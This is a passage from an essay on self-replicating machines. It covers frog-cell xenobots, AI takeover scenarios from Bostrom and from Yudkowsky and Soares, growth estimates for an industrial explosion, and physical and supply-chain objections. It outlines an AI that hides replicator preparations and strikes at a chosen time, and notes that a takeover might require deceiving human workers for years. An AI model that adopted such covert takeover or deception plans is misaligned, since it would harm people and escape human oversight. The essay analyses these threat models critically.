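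The "xenobots" of 2021 attracted the most attention. Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard took stem cells from frog embryos and let them form balls of about 3,000 cells. The balls grew tiny beating hairs and swam. When the researchers put them in a dish of loose frog cells, the balls pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of at least about 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls in about five days, and some of the new balls made further piles.

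The researchers provided the dish, the water and new loose cells for each generation. Each cell already had a complete frog genome and its own food store. Ball-shaped xenobots replicated for at most two generations before the piles of cells they gathered were too small to develop into swimmers. The team then used an evolutionary algorithm on a supercomputer to find a better shape, which looked something like an open mouth. Blackiston cut cell clusters into that shape by hand, and these replicated for up to four generations. Their offspring were balls again, so the xenobots did not pass on the improved shape.

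### Small machines in arguments about AI takeover

The most quoted scenario comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, then prepares in secret. It spreads replicators around the world, too thinly for anyone to notice. At a set time, tiny factories everywhere produce weapons, including mosquito-like robots that seek out people. Bostrom added that a superintelligence could probably think of a more effective plan, or might gain power through politics, finance or existing weapons.

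The intelligence behind the plan in this passage comes from a single AI, which invented the replicators, chose when to act and hid the preparations. The robots are numerous and coordinated, but each needs only to recognise a target, and the group might be no cleverer than Lem's flies. Bostrom's collective superintelligence, made of many minds that think together, is a separate idea.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely less on any particular weapon in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that an AI much more capable than people would win a conflict with humanity, even if nobody can predict how, just as an ordinary chess player can be sure of losing to a strong program without knowing its moves. In their fictional example, an AI called Sable first uses computers, money and people, and only later molecular machines. They see living cells as proof that tiny self-copying factories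 are possible, and expect a superintelligence to design better ones than evolution did.

Here too the intelligence is in a large system, and the remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose is aimed at such systems. They want strict international limits on collections of advanced AI chips, and MIRI, the research institute Soares leads, published a draft treaty alongside the book. Such limits would do little against swarms of simple robots, but they make sense if the danger comes from the system that designs the robots.

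This argument does not depend on mechanosynthesis being possible, since the AI could use some other method, so it provides little evidence about molecular machines. The chess comparison also assumes that intelligence decides the contest, but in the physical world an AI may lack the means to carry out a good plan.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, studied how an AI could get those pieces in their 2025 analysis *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect growth in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robots, and finally much smaller machines take over from the robots. They estimate that robot factories using current technology could copy themselves about once a year, and that nanotechnology might eventually do so in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation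 between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, also covers the case for weekly doubling and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for the robot stage without assuming any new physical technology. He used American government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast the American economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it could. He found that it would double about every year, or every 20 months if half the output went to people's needs. Today's economy cannot grow that fast because nobody can manufacture workers to staff new factories.

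If output doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, and a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Binder expects slower growth at first, with total production taking several years to double. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was already doubling every six months. If that continued, annual output would pass 16 million after five years, but such trends often slow as an industry grows.

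Binder's robots are mostly factory arms, excavators and cranes. Whether each robot carries a capable computer or is controlled from a data centre, its abilities come from AI that somebody has already developed. Binder, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares all discuss what intelligence could do with many bodies. Their arguments give no reason to think that many simple bodies would produce intelligence.

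### Experiments, biological limits and supply chains

Critics of these scenarios object that even a very fast AI has to wait for experiments. A series of 50 week-long experiments, each depending on the one before, would take almost a year, however quickly the AI analysed the results. Defenders reply that an AI could run independent experiments in parallel, learn more from each and replace others with simulations. Their best example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins in minutes, where laboratory work can take months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined since the 1950s. Nobody has a comparable collection of results for dry mechanosynthesis, so an AI would first have to produce one.

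Another objection is that evolution has already brought living things close to some physical limits. The physicist Jeremy England calculated in 2013 that a gut bacterium dividing at its usual speed must give off at least about a fifth of the heat it does. A machine that copied itself equally fast, out of similarly durable material, therefore could not be thousands of times more efficient. Living things are much further from other limits. Most crops store only about 1 percent of the sunlight they receive, while good solar panels convert over 20 percent. A replicator with such panels might grow up to about 20 times as fast as a plant if its body took no more energy to build. Such growth would be a serious ecological threat, though much slower than doubling every 100 seconds.

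Supply chains are the main obstacle to self-replication for larger robots. A robot that assembles another robot still needs chips, magnets, bearings and purified metals, and the most advanced machines for making chips have over 100,000 parts. Binder argues that the whole economy would replicate, and his tables include what each industry needs from the others. He also argues that replication would not stop if a few jobs could only be done by people. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

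A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* suggested avoiding supply chains by growing robots from living tissue. Fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and an insect rebuilds its whole body when it turns from a larva into an adult. But flies grow this fast only when something else has already grown their food, and nobody knows how to turn a mass of flies into a large working robot.

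Size also affects how easily people could notice and stop the process. An economy that copies itself needs mines, ports and power stations, which are hard to hide, and it would depend on human workers for the first several years. An AI trying to take over this way would have to keep those workers' cooperation, or deceive them, throughout those years. A molecular replicator could grow unnoticed at first and would need few helpers, but someone would have to invent it.
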